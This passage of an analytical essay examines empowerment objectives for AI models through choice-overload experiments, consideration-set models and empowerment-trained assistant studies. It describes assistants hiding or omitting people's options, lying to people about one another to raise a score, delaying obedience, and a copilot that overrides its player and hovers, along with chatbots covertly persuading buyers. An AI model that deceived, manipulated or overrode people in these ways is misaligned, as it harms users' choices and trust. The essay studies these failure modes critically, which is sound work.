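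Proposition 7 also covers only a single list from which someone picks once. Sorting the options into groups can help her find the one she wants. If the assistant arranges 25 options in five groups of five, and she chooses a group and then an option within it, the same model (with $\beta=3$) puts her success rate at 63%, compared with 46% for one list of 25. Goal-attainment power rises too, by nearly one bit. But with 125 options in three layers, it rises again, from 3.30 bits to 4.25, while her success rate falls to 39%.

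Heitzig and Potham's assistant can also deal with mistakes by asking for confirmation. They work through a case in which someone orders the assistant to do A or B and gets each answer wrong 10% of the time. If she fails to confirm, she starts again. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the assistant does best to ask once, which raises her discounted chance of getting what she wants from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking a second time would lower it slightly, because it takes longer and gives her another chance to reject the right answer by accident. An assistant that maximised channel capacity would have no reason to ask.

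The 2025 version of Heitzig and Potham's work also lets $\beta$ vary from one situation to another. This gives the assistant an incentive to put people in situations where they choose well, perhaps by explaining the options better. On the list of eight, raising the woman's $\beta$ from 3 to 4 would raise her success rate from 74% to 89%. But if the assistant can add options freely, it will then lengthen the list to 54, and her success rate will fall back to 51%.

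### What experiments on choice overload have found

All of this follows from an assumption about how people choose. Psychologists have tested a similar idea, called *choice overload*, that a larger selection can leave people less willing to choose or less happy with what they chose.

Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published the best-known experiment in 2000. They set up a tasting table at an upscale grocery store with either 6 or 24 exotic jams, and gave everyone who stopped a $1 coupon for any jam of that brand. The larger display drew more people, but only 3% of its visitors bought a jam with the coupon, compared with 30% at the smaller one. In a second experiment, people chose from 6 or 30 chocolates. Those with 30 options enjoyed choosing more but rated the chocolate they chose lower, at 5.5 out of 7 compared with 6.3. When offered a box of chocolates or money as payment, 12% of the people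 with 30 options took the chocolates, compared with 48% of those with six.

Several attempts to repeat these results have failed. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) describes a repeat of the jam study in an upscale German supermarket. The repeat had about twice as many participants and found no harm from the larger display. A laboratory repeat of the chocolate study found no difference between 6 and 30 chocolates, and a version with jelly beans also failed to find the effect. Each repeat differed slightly from the original in procedure and culture, but if such small differences can make the effect disappear, it can't be very robust.

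The same paper pools 63 comparisons from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. Only 13 of its 29 sources were journal articles, and the rest were unpublished manuscripts. The small selections averaged seven options and the large ones 34. Scheibehenne and colleagues expressed each result in standard deviations, positive for overload and negative where more choice was better. The average was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12.

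Effects varied around the average of zero by more than chance would produce. The standard deviation between studies was about 0.35, so effects of a third of a standard deviation in either direction would be ordinary. Much of this variation came from a few extreme results. When Scheibehenne and colleagues dropped the six highest and six lowest, the average hardly moved and most of the excess variation disappeared. They also found more overload in journal articles than in unpublished work, and less in later experiments than in earlier ones, a common pattern when researchers follow up a striking first result. The effect did not vary consistently with the size of the large selection.

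Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, came to a different conclusion from 99 comparisons with 7,202 participants. Once they took into account the conditions under which people were choosing, the overall effect of a larger selection was significant. Chernev and colleagues identify four conditions that make overload more likely:

- the decision task is difficult;
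- the set of options is complex;
- people are unsure what they prefer;
- people mainly want to get the choice over with little effort.

The two analyses disagree less than their headline findings suggest. The 2010 analysis also found that people with expertise or firm preferences benefit from more choice, by about half a standard deviation relative to everyone else. The average effect depends on the mix of easy and hard choices that experimenters happened to study, so an assistant couldn't apply it to a particular person.

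Individual experiments in the 2010 analysis show this more clearly, although most were small. In three studies by Alexander Chernev from 2003, people with an ideal product in mind did better with the larger selection, by roughly 0.3 standard deviations, and people without one did worse, by 0.5 to 0.7. Increasing a selection of pencils from 6 to 30 made little difference when the pencils differed in one attribute, but produced an overload effect of 0.81 when they differed in six. One chocolate study found an effect of 1.21 under time pressure and 0.08 without it, though it had only 21 people in each condition.

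The newest work has not settled the matter. Yeganloo, Moran and Jafri (2025), in *Let Me Think About It*, a working paper on charitable giving, report that offering more charities increased donations and improved donors' experience. They call the problem of having too few options "choice deprivation". Earlier charity experiments in the 2010 analysis had mixed results, with three of the four comparisons leaning towards more choice. *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens* notes that even the meta-analyses look inconsistent. Using mathematical analysis and simulation, it argues that one pattern in the results probably arises from only one type of mechanism.

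### How well the model fits people

If the Boltzmann model with $\beta=3$ were right, going from 7 options to 34 would cut the chance of getting the wanted one from 77% to 38%. A loss that large, affecting nearly everyone, should show up at least partly as lower satisfaction in the pooled results, but on average satisfaction does not fall. The comparison is loose because the experiments record whether people choose at all and how they feel about the choice afterwards, but seldom whether they picked the option they had wanted. Most could not have recorded this, because experimenters deliberately used unfamiliar products so that participants would not arrive with a favourite.

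The model differs from the experiments in more than its numbers. In the model, a person knows what she wants and fails to pick it, whereas experiments find overload mostly among people who don't yet know what they want. People with a definite preference tend to do better with more to choose from. Someone who wants a particular jam, for example, can scan the shelf for the label. The model also doesn't allow for people walking away without buying anything, as most of the shoppers at the large jam display did.

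Its treatment of similar options looks wrong too. It gives each wrong option the same weight, so eleven wall colours make the woman as likely to miss her nursing course as eleven other nursing courses would. Scheibehenne and colleagues review earlier work suggesting that choice overload occurs only when no option is clearly best and many are attractive. As a selection grows, the differences between attractive options shrink, which is one proposed reason why choosing gets harder. On this evidence, a woman set on nursing would ignore the wall colours. She would be more likely to miss the good course among forty nursing courses with slightly different fees, timetables and entry requirements, particularly if she had to decide by Friday.

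This means the mechanism still applies, but in fewer cases. Experiments on overload may also understate the harm of padding in one respect. The options they add are usually about as attractive as the existing ones, so a larger selection is more likely to include something that suits a given person. Trivial options don't have this benefit, and people still have to spend time weeding them out.

Designers will find $\beta$ hard to set because it varies between choices, even for the same person. It would have to be lower when options are complicated, time is short, or people are unsure of their preferences. Choosing a career has most of these features, and people do it too rarely to get much practice or give an assistant much data. Designers can more easily estimate $\beta$ from films and groceries, which people choose every week and know well. Those estimates would be too high for careers, so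 the assistant would make its lists too long for the choices that matter most to people.

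## Shaping which options people notice

A person can also lose an available option because she never notices it, even when the list is short and tidy. Marketing researchers call the options someone weighs her *consideration set*. An assistant that ranks results, answers questions and makes suggestions can change that set without changing which options are available.

### Options that are open but unseen

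Economists usually infer what people prefer from what they choose. If a shopper takes one thing when another was available, they assume she likes the first at least as much. As Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) point out in *Revealed Attention*, this follows only if she knew about the other one. Someone who picks the best result on the first page of a search might have preferred something on the second.

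They list other habits that narrow a consideration set. People look only at the three cheapest suppliers, or the most advertised products, or the bikes in whichever shop has the widest range. All these habits obey one rule. Write $S$ for the available options and $\Gamma(S)$ for the ones the person considers. Then

$$\Gamma(S)=\Gamma(S\setminus\{x\})\quad\text{whenever } x\notin\Gamma(S)$$

Removing an option that a person was not considering leaves her consideration set unchanged. This rule clearly holds for someone who doesn't know the option exists. Masatlioglu and colleagues argue that it also holds for someone who deliberately chose which options to look into. If she had wanted to consider another option, she could have added it to her set before the unconsidered one was removed.

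This makes it easy to remove an option in two steps. An assistant could move the nursing course to the fifth page of results, then let it lapse a month later. The woman's choices would not change when it lapsed, so they would not show that she had lost an option.

### The chance of noticing

Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, attach a probability to noticing. A person considers each option $a$ with probability $\gamma(a)$, independently of the others, and then takes the best of those she considered. So she chooses $a$ when she notices it and misses everything she likes better:

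$$p(a)=\gamma(a)\prod_{b\succ a}\bigl(1-\gamma(b)\bigr)$$

The product runs over every available option $b$ that she prefers to $a$. If she notices no options, she ends up with a default, such as leaving the shop or not voting. In a working-paper version under the same title, Manzini and Mariotti (2012) give the example of a hurried doctor who overlooks the disease that fits the symptoms. The doctor could have judged that diagnosis well but never thought of it.

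The woman in the earlier example has eight options, and nursing is the one she wants most. At first she notices each option 90% of the time. Then the assistant stops mentioning nursing, and she notices it only 10% of the time. Because nursing is her first choice, she chooses it whenever she notices it, so her chance of choosing it also falls from 90% to 10%. The table adds a third case, in which the assistant removes the nursing course.

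| | Noticed 90% of the time | Noticed 10% of the time | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance she chooses nursing | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Empowerment | 3.00 bits | 3.00 bits | 2.81 bits |
| Effective empowerment | 0.52 bits | 0.94 bits | 0.52 bits |
| Goal-attainment power, with noticing modelled | 2.70 bits | 2.51 bits | 2.50 bits |

Empowerment does not change in the second case, because it also counts options she has never heard of. It would stay at 3.00 bits even if she noticed each of the eight options only 10% of the time. She would then have a 43% chance of noticing none of them and carrying on as she was.

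Effective empowerment nearly doubles because, as with mistakes on a long list, her choices become harder to predict. She takes nursing only occasionally, and otherwise she usually takes her second choice. Removing the course brings the figure back to 0.52 bits, because she then takes her second choice as regularly as she used to take her first. An assistant that compared only the first and last columns would find no loss.

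In this model, unlike the Boltzmann one, options she likes less than nursing don't affect her chance of choosing it. That fits better with the evidence that people with firm preferences cope well with long lists. The result depends on the assumption that her chance of noticing an option doesn't depend on what else is available. Manzini and Mariotti cite a study of product brands in support of this assumption, but call it substantive. Masatlioglu and colleagues mention a rival model in which a shopper overlooks a product on a crowded shelf but would notice it among fewer products. If that is right, padding a list can make people less likely to notice an option on it.

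### What a model of human behaviour can catch

Goal-attainment power does fall when the assistant hides the course, if the assistant's model of the woman includes noticing. Her chance of attaining each goal is then her chance of noticing the option that serves it. With the reliability exponent at 2, hiding the course lowers the sum inside the logarithm from $8\times0.81=6.48$ to $7\times0.81+0.01=5.68$. The score falls almost as much as it would if the course were abolished, which seems right.

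The score therefore depends on the behaviour model. Heitzig and Potham mention "information constraints" among the reasons why people fall short of their goals, but the models they use don't give each option its own probability of being noticed. Under a Boltzmann model with $\beta=3$ for the whole list, the woman's score is 2.14 bits whether the nursing course is at the top of the first page or the bottom of the tenth.

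Designers could in principle estimate the missing probabilities. Manzini and Mariotti show that $\gamma(a)$ can be calculated from how often a person ends up with the default, written $a^*$, when she faces three different pairs of options:

$$\gamma(a)=1-\sqrt{\frac{p(a^*,\{a,b\})\;p(a^*,\{a,c\})}{p(a^*,\{b,c\})}}$$

If she takes neither option 5% of the time when $a$ is paired with either $b$ or $c$, and 25% of the time when $b$ is paired with $c$, she notices $a$ 90% of the time. This method doesn't require knowing which option she prefers, but it does require the same person to choose many times from different combinations of the same few options, with the same habits of attention. Such data might come from someone buying groceries online, but hardly ever from someone choosing a career.

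Even with perfect estimates, the score weights all goals equally, so greater attention to other options can offset the loss from hiding the nursing course. If the woman goes from noticing five of her other options 90% of the time to noticing them every time, her score rises to 2.73 bits, slightly above its level before the assistant hid the course.

The exponent causes another problem when attention is scarce. Say she has time to look at four options out of eight. If the assistant picks a fresh four at random each time, each option has a 50% chance of being noticed, so the sum is $8\times0.25=2$ and the score is one bit. If it always shows the same four, the sum is 4 and the score is two bits. The assistant therefore scores higher by permanently hiding half her options, and under the Neutrality axiom its score is the same whichever half it hides. If it chose at random, it would hide at least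 one of her three valued options 93% of the time.

That calculation assumes she looks once. If she can wait and look at a second random four, her chance of seeing any given option is 75%, the sum is 4.5, and rotating the list beats fixing it. So an assistant that plans far enough ahead would often have a reason to vary what it shows. That reason is weakest when the woman has a deadline, or decides once and cannot go back.

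### Which policies get a button

Heitzig and Potham describe a case in which the assistant directly decides what a person can ask for. It has a few buttons and labels each with one of its policies, or ways it is prepared to behave. The person presses a button, and the assistant must follow that policy. Heitzig and Potham assume a single person who never makes mistakes and an assistant that optimizes only her immediate power. Under these assumptions, the assistant looks for the set of labels that best covers her possible goals, scoring each goal by her chance of achieving it with the most helpful button.

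The following numbers are invented. The assistant has two buttons and three policies to choose from. "Decorate" can give her any of eight wall colours, and "cook" can give her any of four dinners, each with a 90% chance of success. "Apply" is certain to get her a place on the nursing course. The goal set lists every colour and every dinner separately.

| Buttons | Sum inside the logarithm | Score |
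|---|---|---|
| Decorate and cook | 9.72 | 3.28 bits |
| Decorate and apply | 7.48 | 2.90 bits |
| Cook and apply | 4.24 | 2.08 bits |

The nursing policy gets no button, so the woman has no way to ask the assistant to fill in the application, although it still can. If the goal set had listed "repaint" and "eat a home-cooked dinner" as one goal each, those policies would have contributed 0.81 each and "apply" would have contributed 1, so "apply" would have had a button. How finely someone divides up the goals therefore determines which ones the woman hears about.

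Finding the exact best set of labels may be impossible, so Heitzig and Potham suggest a variant of *k-means clustering*, a standard way of sorting things into a fixed number of groups. The assistant picks one goal at random for each button and works out the best policy for it. It then assigns every goal to the policy that serves it best, finds the best policy for each group, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing.

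A rare goal can drop out even if it is picked as a starting goal. If the two starting goals are nursing and blue walls, the colours all join the blue group. The dinners suit neither policy but must still be assigned to a group. If they join the nursing group, it then contains four goals that "cook" serves and one that "apply" serves, so "cook" wins the next round by 3.24 to 1.

With only two buttons for three policies, one policy has to be left out. A designer who knew nothing about people's goals might think it reasonable to cover as many of them as possible. A third button marked "something else", with a text box, would be easy to add and would let her ask for the nursing application, but only if it occurred to her that the assistant could help with it.

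### False beliefs about other people

Some options exist only if other people cooperate, so a person's view of them depends on what she expects others to do. Suppose the nursing course will run only if ten people enrol. Ten people want to, but each thinks the other nine will stay away, so nobody enrols. An assistant could fill the course by falsely telling each of them that the other nine had already enrolled, and all ten would get what they wanted.

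Heitzig and Potham expect that their assistant might give people incorrect beliefs about each other when correct ones would make goals harder to attain, though they have not analysed this formally. They hesitate to call this a fault, since the assistant would do so only where that raised total human power as the objective measures it. But the assistant could make a colleague's offer of help look unreliable if that led the woman to options that scored better.

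They suggest adding a penalty for the gap between what people believe about one another's behaviour and what the assistant's model predicts. This would discourage the lie about enrolments. It would do less for the woman who has never heard of the nursing course, because she may have no false belief about anyone. To help her, the penalty would also have to cover what people don't know about their own options.

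### Agendas and wants

Political scientists argued about a similar gap in the 1960s. Robert Dahl had studied power in New Haven by recording whose proposals prevailed when people openly disagreed. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that this method misses the power to keep an issue from coming up. A group that limits public debate to questions that don't threaten it may never have to win a vote. Effective empowerment has the same weakness as Dahl's method, because it also starts from people's observed choices.

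Steven Lukes went further in *Power: A Radical View*, first published in 1974. He argued that power can also work by shaping what people want, so that they accept their situation and have no grievance to keep off the agenda. Heitzig and Potham cite the book, but their score takes no account of which goals the woman actually has, so talking her out of wanting to be a nurse would leave it unchanged. (Persuasion of that kind raises separate problems for any score that weights options by what people currently want.)

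The comparison with politics is limited because a dominant group usually gains something when an issue stays off the agenda. The assistant with two buttons has no interest in whether anyone becomes a nurse, and leaves the policy out because it serves one listed goal. Bachrach and Baratz did allow that people can put up such barriers without meaning to, and the result for the woman is the same. But a designer looking for the cause of the missing button would find it in the assistant's list of goals, not in a hostile motive.

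### Experiments on AI and attention

In behavioural economics, a *nudge* is a change in how a choice is presented that shifts what people do without removing options or altering incentives. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) takes this definition from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein. A nudge therefore does not change channel capacity. Experiments are needed to show how much an AI system can shift people's choices this way.

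*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,012 regular e-book readers. Each reader chose a book to receive from a real Kindle catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Depending on the condition, the system placed these books first, or the chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them.

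| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books ranked high | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide the fact | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were, counting zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

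Ranking, the purest way to control what people notice, had little effect. People using the search page picked a sponsored book 22.4% of the time, which is not reliably different from the 20% expected by chance. The chatbot that did nothing more than show sponsored books first did beat chance, but its lead over the search page was not significant. Persuasion had a much larger effect, but it works on both attention and judgement, since a chatbot that praises one book is also leaving others out, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

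The experiment also doesn't show that people ended up with worse books. Sponsorship was random, so the promoted books were on average as good as the rest. When Salvi and colleagues offered participants $1 in place of the book, between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between conditions. After participants learned which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion conditions and by 1.2 points on the search page, where the drop could be chance. People might resist more if an assistant steered them from a nursing course towards wall colours. The models were also instructed to sell, so the experiment shows how far a chatbot can move choices, but not whether an empowerment objective would ever lead it to try.

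*From Prompt to Purchase* (2026) tracks people's web browsing after an assistant has named a brand. People with no recorded earlier interest in the brand went on to search for it, visit its site or go to a retailer, as one would expect if the assistant had added it to the options they were considering. The study is observational, so something else in the same session may have drawn them to the brand. It also has no record of the brands the assistant could have named but didn't, which is the information needed to study hidden options.

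The questions an assistant asks can also influence what people consider. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tests this with a simulated shopping agent. A shopper asked only about colour and price may never get to say what else she cares about. The test used invented preferences and no human participants, so it can show that this kind of influence is possible, but not how often people would be misled.

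An AI agent has its own consideration set, so handing it the search does not remove the problem. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) put AI shopping agents in a simulated market and varied how many search results they received. Most models contacted only a few businesses regardless of the number of results, though Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted them all. Longer lists left the simulated customers worse off. The smallest loss when the list grew from three results to a hundred was 4.3%, with GPT-4o. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* also cites recent experiments in which language-model agents were more easily swayed than people by how a choice was presented. The shopping agents in the simulation were trying to fill a customer's order, and none was trying to raise an empowerment score. An agent with that goal might search more widely, because it can't offer options from businesses it never contacts.

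### Disempowerment in ordinary conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million everyday conversations with Claude, an assistant made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain both work. The conversations took place between 12 and 19 December 2025. The study counts a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values.

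In one of its examples, a woman who cares about a forest but is short of time asks an AI to write her comment on a plan to clear the forest. The comment does not reflect her position. She could still have written her own, but Sharma and colleagues stress that their definition is about what happens to a person, not what she is capable of. Channel capacity measures only what she is capable of, so it would show no loss here.

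Transcripts seldom reveal what someone values. The study therefore mostly measures the *potential* for disempowerment, which it divides into three kinds:

- *reality distortion*, where the conversation could give the user false beliefs;
- *value judgement distortion*, where the user hands moral judgements to the AI;
- *action distortion*, where the user hands over decisions or actions that involve her values.

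One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. More than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard when there are only four levels. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day if there were a hundred million conversations daily. Severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer, though each kind appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. People are likely to find most of the options they value in relationships and lifestyle.

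The study also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted taking the AI's advice. It found actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and actual action distortion in 0.018%, and detected no actual distortion of value judgements. In the cases of action distortion, users typically sent a partner or relative a message that the AI had drafted, and some wrote afterwards that "it wasn't me".

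These drafted messages come closest to the problem of unnoticed options. Someone with a finished text in front of her may not stop to think what else she could say, or whether to say anything. But the study did not record which alternatives people had considered, so this explanation of the harm is a guess. The study's method would also tend to miss the cases that matter most here, because it detects harm when a user mentions it in the same conversation, and a person who never learns of an option can't report losing it. Sharma and colleagues regard their figures for actual harm as a likely lower bound.

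The rates apply to one company's assistants. Companies commonly train such assistants partly on human feedback, and the study did not examine any system trained to maximise empowerment. Its results still suggest why feedback alone is a poor safeguard. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users had actually adopted false beliefs. The share was below average where users had acted against their values, often because they already regretted it.

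Sharma and colleagues then tested a *preference model*, a system that scores an assistant's answers during training according to what people are expected to like. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and selected the ones the preference model scored highest. This barely changed the share of disempowering answers. The preference model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but its scores still gave the assistant no clear incentive to stop making decisions for users.

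## What assistants trained on empowerment have done in experiments

Sharma and colleagues studied an ordinary commercial assistant. Researchers have also trained a few assistants on empowerment scores, mostly in small simulated worlds, and many of the results are encouraging. But an experiment can reveal hollow options only if the score can rise while the person loses something she wants, and that was possible in few of these experiments.

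### Freeing someone who is boxed in

Du and colleagues ran two versions of their block-moving task. In one, two heavy blocks trap a simulated person in a corner of the grid, and in the other, four blocks surround her in the centre. They ran 100 trials with randomly placed goals and counted a trial as a failure if she had not reached her goal after 1,000 steps. The comparison assistant inferred her goal from her movements, starting from a list of candidate goals.

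| Assistant | Success from corner (mean steps) | Success from centre (mean steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Infers goal from two candidates, one correct | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers goal from two candidates, neither correct | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers goal, every space a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| Maximises the variance proxy | 99% (8.79) | 100% (6.71) |

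The averages leave out failed trials. Goal inference is faster when its list of possible goals is short and correct. When the list is long or wrong, it fails about half the time if the person starts in the centre. The empowerment assistant always gets her out, but from the centre she needs nearly twice as many steps as with the best version of goal inference.

Success means reaching the goal, so the experiment measures access to an option she values. But the goals were random. If a goal is equally likely to be in any cell, opening more cells makes it more likely that she can reach it, so it is right to count every cell equally.

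People's goals usually cluster. Suppose a grid has 24 closed cells, and 90% of people want to reach one of the same four. An assistant that can open either those four or the other twenty would score 2 bits of empowerment for opening the four and 4.32 bits for opening the twenty, so it opens the twenty. Only 10% of people then get where they want to go.

Heitzig and Potham's gridworld has the same limitation. In their 2025 version, a locked door separates a simulated person from a green square she wants to reach. The robot can fetch a key, but nobody tells it about the square, and every open cell counts as a possible goal. They trained the robot five times from random starting points, with a reliability exponent of 2 and discount factors of 0.99. In all five runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step aside to let her through.

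Stepping aside is impressive because the robot got no separate reward for it. It learned each step because reaching new cells raised the person's power. But the door that opened up the most new cells also led to the green square, so the robot never had to choose between opening up more cells and giving access to the square.

A second door would make this a test for hollow options. Suppose the person can already reach four cells and the robot's key works only once. One door leads only to the green square, and the other leads to an empty hall of ten cells. Ignoring delay and mistakes, opening the first door would raise her empowerment to $\log_2 5=2.32$ bits and opening the second would raise it to $\log_2 14=3.81$ bits, so a robot following the score would usually open the door to the hall.

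Franzmeyer and Malinowski tested their assistant in three environments where another agent needed help to succeed. It did about as well as assistants trained explicitly to cooperate, and sometimes better. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* that Franzmeyer and Malinowski's count of reachable states ignores the other agent's own actions. An agent that someone else carries from place to place could therefore score well without controlling where it goes. The other agent's success is a useful check on the assistant, but more choice and more success tend to go together in tasks designed so that the agent needs help.

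### Sharing a kitchen and writing code

Myers and colleagues trained an assistant on effective empowerment. It did better than earlier methods on simple benchmarks, and they then tried it in a richer setting, Overcooked, a video game in which players share a kitchen. The game has a clear measure of success that is separate from the assistant's score, so it could in principle reveal an assistant that gave its partner plenty of influence over things that didn't help with the cooking. It couldn't show what happens when people want different things and some of those things are easier to provide than others.

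In a study with 18 participants, Ellis and colleagues compared a coding assistant trained on empowerment with a strong alternative. Participants preferred the empowerment assistant 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and participants accepted them at a 31% higher rate. In a separate test with simulated programmers, the success rate on hard coding problems was on average 192% higher, or nearly triple, with the empowerment assistant than with one trained simply to imitate examples.

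These are the most practical results so far, and they suggest why this design is less prone than the others to leaving people with hollow options. An assistant that writes only the predictable part of a program doesn't add trivial choices to make up for the ones it takes over.

Code that is predictable for most programmers may not be what a particular programmer wants. If most would store a date in the usual format, the assistant may write that line for someone who had a reason to do otherwise. She can delete it, but only if she notices. Acceptance rates can't detect this problem, because a programmer who overlooked the alternative and one who considered and rejected it both accept the suggestion. An experimenter could test for it by giving participants unusual requirements and checking how many of those requirements the finished code meets.

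### The lander that hovers

Du and colleagues also tested their approach on Lunar Lander, a game in which a player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Most people find it very hard. A *copilot*, a program that receives the player's inputs and can change them, shares control of the craft. It gets a reward for landing at the right place but isn't given that location, so it has to infer it from the player's last 20 inputs.

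Du and colleagues trained one copilot on this reward alone and another with an added bonus:

$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c\,\mathcal{E}$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the player's empowerment, estimated by the variance proxy from the lander's final positions in ten random continuations of the flight. The constant $c$ sets the weight of the bonus. Of the values tried, which ranged from 0.00001 to 10, 0.001 worked best.

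The first tests used four simulated pilots with different faults. A pilot that took the wrong action 30% of the time landed successfully in 11.6% of games alone, 8.5% with the ordinary copilot and 30.7% with the empowerment copilot. A pilot that tended to repeat its last action did about equally well with either copilot, at 38.4% and 37.3%. The other two pilots did better with the empowerment copilot, though neither landed more than 11% of the time.

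Twenty people then played 50 games with each copilot, in balanced order and without knowing how the two differed. They landed 17% of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the empowerment copilot, a highly significant difference. They also agreed more strongly that the empowerment copilot made parts of the task easier (6.4 out of 7, compared with 5.55). They rated their control higher with it too (4.7, compared with 3.6), but this difference was no longer significant after a correction for the number of questions asked.

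Players' comments suggested that the copilot steadied the craft but took away some of their control over the left and right thrusters. Most players could manage with this trade of one kind of control for another, and it was worth making because a slower, steadier craft is easier to land.

Du and colleagues found that with a larger $c$, the copilot tends to override the player and hover, and can prevent landing altogether. A hovering craft can still drift in any direction, so its simulated futures spread more widely than those of a craft on the ground, which has far fewer places to go. Hovering therefore keeps scoring well until the craft lands.

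The weight of 0.001 kept the incentive to hover small. Ignoring discounting, a copilot that hovered for a full game of 1,000 steps would collect a total bonus equal to the variance at a single step. With a weight of 1, the bonus would be a thousand times larger and could easily outweigh the reward for landing.

Of these experiments, this one came closest to showing hollow option preservation. The empowerment score stays high because the craft can still go to many places, but the player can't land it, which is her goal. The problem showed up because landing was a goal outside the score and used up the options the score counted. The successful copilot was also rewarded for landing, so its results don't show that an assistant can do well on empowerment alone.

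### Options that are for keeping, not for using

Landing is an example of a wider difficulty, the *commitment problem*. People often keep options open so that they can eventually take one, and taking one usually closes off others. Someone who spends her savings can't spend them on something else, and someone who marries gives up other possible marriages. An assistant that rewards open options can protect such a choice for years and still discourage the person from making it.

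Suppose a person has $E_0$ bits of empowerment while a choice is open, and a lower figure $E_1$ for good once she has made it. The assistant adds up her empowerment over time, with a discount factor $\gamma$ per step. If she commits at step $t+1$ instead of step $t$, the total changes by

$$\gamma^t\,(E_0-E_1)$$

This is positive for any discount factor above zero, so at each step the assistant's objective favors her waiting one more. The calculation doesn't include her enjoyment of the marriage or the holiday.

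Stephen Zhao put an objection of this kind to Cannell, who replied that the discount rate could be tuned. Tuning does help when a commitment costs options now and returns them later. Suppose the woman in the earlier example has 3 bits of empowerment. A three-year nursing course would bring that down to 1 bit while she studied and raise it to 4 bits afterwards. Enrolling loses 2 bits a year for three years and then gains 1 bit a year, so over a long life it pays if

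$$\frac{\gamma^3}{1-\gamma} > \frac{2(1-\gamma^3)}{1-\gamma}$$

or $\gamma^3>2/3$. An assistant with a yearly discount factor above about 0.87 would favour the course, and a less patient one would oppose it. So a designer could choose the discount factor to get the right answer here, and much of what Cannell has in mind, such as acquiring skills and wealth, has this shape.

Other commitments permanently reduce a person's options. Moving near her mother left the woman with two later situations, or 1 bit, while staying left ten, or 3.32 bits. If that difference is permanent, the assistant opposes the move at any setting. A designer could add a separate reward for what people enjoy, as Du and colleagues did for landing, but would then need to know what people enjoy, and the approach was attractive because it didn't require that knowledge.

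### Does the assistant eventually obey?

Heitzig and Potham argue that goal-attainment power handles this better. If the assistant never carries out a person's order, she can't attain the goal, so her score is low from the start. They accept that the assistant has a reason to delay an irreversible action, because the person keeps her power to decide in the meantime, but conclude that the assistant will eventually obey.

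Their formal support is Proposition 8, the confirmation example described earlier. The assistant first commits to a number $k$, the order for A or B plus $k-1$ confirmations, and it does the wrong thing only if the person gives the wrong answer all $k$ times. With an error rate of $\epsilon$ and a discount factor of $\gamma$ per step, her discounted chance of getting what she wants is

$$C_k=\frac{\gamma^k(1-\epsilon)^k}{1-\gamma^k\left(1-(1-\epsilon)^k-\epsilon^k\right)}$$

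The top line is the chance that she gets every answer right the first time, discounted for the $k$ steps this takes. The bottom line adds in the later attempts after rounds in which her answers disagreed. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the results are:

| Answers required ($k$) | Discounted chance of getting what she wants |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 |
| 2 | 0.964 |
| 3 | 0.958 |
| 4 | 0.941 |
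| 10 | 0.767 |

The optimum of one confirmation ($k=2$) is sensitive to small changes in the set-up. The 2025 version did not discount for the time taken by the first round, and with the same numbers its optimum was two confirmations. Greater patience also raises the best number of confirmations. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, the best $k$ is roughly $\ln(1-\gamma)/\ln\epsilon$, so raising $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.999 adds another confirmation.

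The proposition is weak evidence that the assistant obeys, because its assumptions rule out the alternative. The assistant has to commit to a finite $k$, so it can't choose to ask forever. It is also "perfectly impatient", meaning its discount factor $\gamma_r$ is zero and it ignores her power at later steps. This removes the reason for delay that Heitzig and Potham had described. In the 2025 version, they expected the number of confirmations to rise if the assistant cared about later power, but they did not calculate by how much.

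In a simplified case, the person makes no mistakes and the assistant can commit to carrying out her order after any number of steps $N \ge 1$. A and B are the only goals, and whichever she gets is permanent. When $r$ steps remain, her discounted chance of reaching either goal is $\gamma^r$. With the reliability exponent at 2, her power is $I=\log_2(2\gamma^{2r})$ bits, which is close to one bit if the wait is short. Once the assistant has acted, her power is zero bits for the rest of her life.

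Heitzig and Potham's long-term score adds up a penalty for each step, which is $2^{-I}$ if the parameters for inequality and uncertainty are set to 1. The assistant therefore tries to minimise

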